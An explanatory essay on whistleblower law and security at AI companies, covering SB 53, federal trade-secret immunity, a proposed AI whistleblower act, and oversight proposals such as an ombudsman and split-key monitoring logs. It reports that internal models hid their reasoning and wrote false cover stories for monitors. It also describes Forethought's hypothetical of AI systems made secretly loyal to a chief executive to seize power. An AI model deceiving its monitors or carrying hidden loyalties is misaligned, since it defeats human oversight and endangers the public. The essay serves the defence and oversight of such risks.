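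The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects whistleblowers whose evidence is a trade secret. Under the U.S. Code, they face no liability under trade secret law for giving it in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They can also include it in a sealed court filing. The immunity covers contractors and consultants, but it does not excuse breaking into files or stop an employer from firing the whistleblower. According to Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act*, a court first granted the immunity in 2018, to a dismissed manager who had given company secrets to her lawyer.

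SB 53 made some misleading safety statements illegal, so the federal immunity now covers employees who disclose trade secrets to report those statements. The immunity still doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law.

The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would close much of that gap. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, according to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. It would protect them for reporting a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. They could complain to the Labor Department and then sue in federal court. The remedies would include getting their jobs back and double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights, according to congress.wiki's *AI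 Whistleblower Protection Act*.

The bill has stalled in committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026), but it was not yet law. Another federal draft could weaken existing protection by overriding state AI laws for three years, possibly including SB 53 (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

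| | SB 53 | Defend Trade Secrets Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Safety employees for dangers; all employees for violations | Employees, contractors and consultants | Current and former employees, and independent contractors |
| What they can report | Catastrophic risk or a violation of law | Suspected violation of law | Serious danger or a violation of law |
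| To whom | Government or managers | Government or a lawyer, in confidence | Government or managers |
| Main protection | Against retaliation | Against trade secret claims | Against retaliation |
| Does it protect talking to the press? | Not explicitly | No | No |

The largest gap in whistleblower protection is for employees who talk to the press. SB 53 does not explicitly protect an employee who goes public, even when the danger is imminent. FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* shows that another California law lets employees discuss their working conditions but not trade secrets. A tester could probably tell a reporter that her team is overworked, but not what its tests found.

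### What employees told Axios

Employees still talk to reporters despite protections against spies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They told Axios that many employees no longer thought the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models internal, and some people thought companies should stop training new ones.

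The public already knew that executives were worried. In September Anthropic's head of alignment research had written that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. But no company had published this account of the internal debate, and outsiders probably wouldn't have learned of it if employees had kept quiet. The account comes from anonymous sources, so readers can't check how common these fears are. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the company may hold back even at a cost. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputes the main claims.

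Foreign intelligence services could learn from the Axios article that both companies had models far stronger than their public ones, which makes theft more attractive. They could also learn that some employees think their executives are out of touch and may put profit before safety. Recruiters look for people with grievances like these, and could pose as sympathetic journalists to meet them. Security staff therefore have good reason to worry about unauthorized conversations, even when the employee means well.

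Still, the article described problems and gave away little about how to build the models. The leak of OpenAI's instruction to stop some cryptographic research probably helped adversaries more, because it named four types of problem to investigate. A regulator may need such details to act, but the public usually needs only the general warning. Employees who trust a confidential channel would have less reason to go to a reporter.

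### Could secrecy hide misuse by a company's own leaders?

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that the people who control a company's security could themselves be the danger. Even dictators need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or warn others. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group might be able to seize power without their help.

The research organization describes how this could happen inside an AI company. A chief executive demands exclusive access to the most capable systems, citing security or productivity. He replaces engineers with AI systems that obey him, then orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation builds the one after it with the same hidden loyalty, and governments and armies eventually adopt the resulting systems. No other human needs to know about the order, so nobody can report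 it.

This scenario is hypothetical. It requires AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when Forethought published it, and armies would presumably test such systems before using them. But it identifies a weakness in ordinary security, which restricts junior staff more than executives. Whistleblower law can't fix that weakness if no employee sees the misuse.

Weak security would not solve the problem either, because a thief or foreign agent could also insert a hidden loyalty. Forethought recommends strong security that also works against senior executives, and sharing information about what models can do and how the company uses its computing power. It admits that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but notes that no one person could remove others, such as government oversight.

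### Channels that keep secrets and still carry warnings

A government office could receive sensitive reports without exposing them to spies if its staff had security clearances, knowledge of AI and secure storage. Current arrangements fall short. California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act when nobody has broken a law, according to the Institute for Law & AI, and no federal body has established authority over such risks. SB 53 also doesn't require officials to keep the employee's name confidential. The new office would need a duty of confidentiality and the power to demand records. Since officials might want to misuse a company's AI, employees should also be able to report to a second recipient, such as a congressional committee, though each added recipient gives spies another target.

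An independent ombudsman, someone outside management who investigates complaints, could act faster. An employee may not trust a channel run by lawyers whose duty is to the company. The ombudsman would need access to every compartment, a fixed term, and the right to go to the regulator without permission. If the chief executive could dismiss the ombudsman or cut the budget, employees would have little reason to trust the office.

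The ombudsman could also take over RAND's publication review when an employee wants to speak publicly about safety. For example, the office could have ten days to remove technical secrets from a draft, but no power to remove criticism. Executives would not see the draft first. This would give employees a lawful way to reach the press, if the company promised in writing not to punish anyone who used it.

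Monitoring is harder to make safe for whistleblowers, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe two measures that could help. At ISL3, a company can split an encryption key into shares so that nobody can use it alone. At ISL4, it can write security logs to storage that nobody can erase. RAND proposed these measures to stop thefts and cover-ups, but a company could also use them to limit its own searches.

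A company could split the key to its monitoring logs into five shares, with any three needed to open the logs. Management would hold two shares, and the ombudsman and two outsiders would hold one each. Managers then couldn't search the logs for a journalist's source unless at least one independent keyholder agreed. The three independent keyholders could still investigate an executive without management's help.

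The company could still catch spies under this arrangement. If someone tries to copy 300 files at night, the software blocks the transfer and shows the security team a code number instead of a name. To learn the name, the team asks the keyholders, who check what the person tried to copy and where it was going. They could refuse if a test report was going to the attorney general, and agree if a training recipe was going to a private account. A spy might send a safety complaint as cover, but the complaint would not excuse sending the recipe elsewhere.

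The keyholders could make mistakes, and waiting for them could give a real spy time to escape. A rule allowing the security team to suspend an account immediately, before learning whose it is, would reduce the risk from delay. Managers could also bypass the logs by asking staff which colleagues had been acting strangely, so the company would need to ban informal hunts for sources.

The same logs could record what executives ask the company's AI systems to do, including instructions about training the next model. In Forethought's scenario, that record might be the only evidence outside the AI systems. The independent keyholders would need an automatic warning if anyone turned off the recording, and enough technical skill to recognize a dangerous instruction among millions of ordinary ones.
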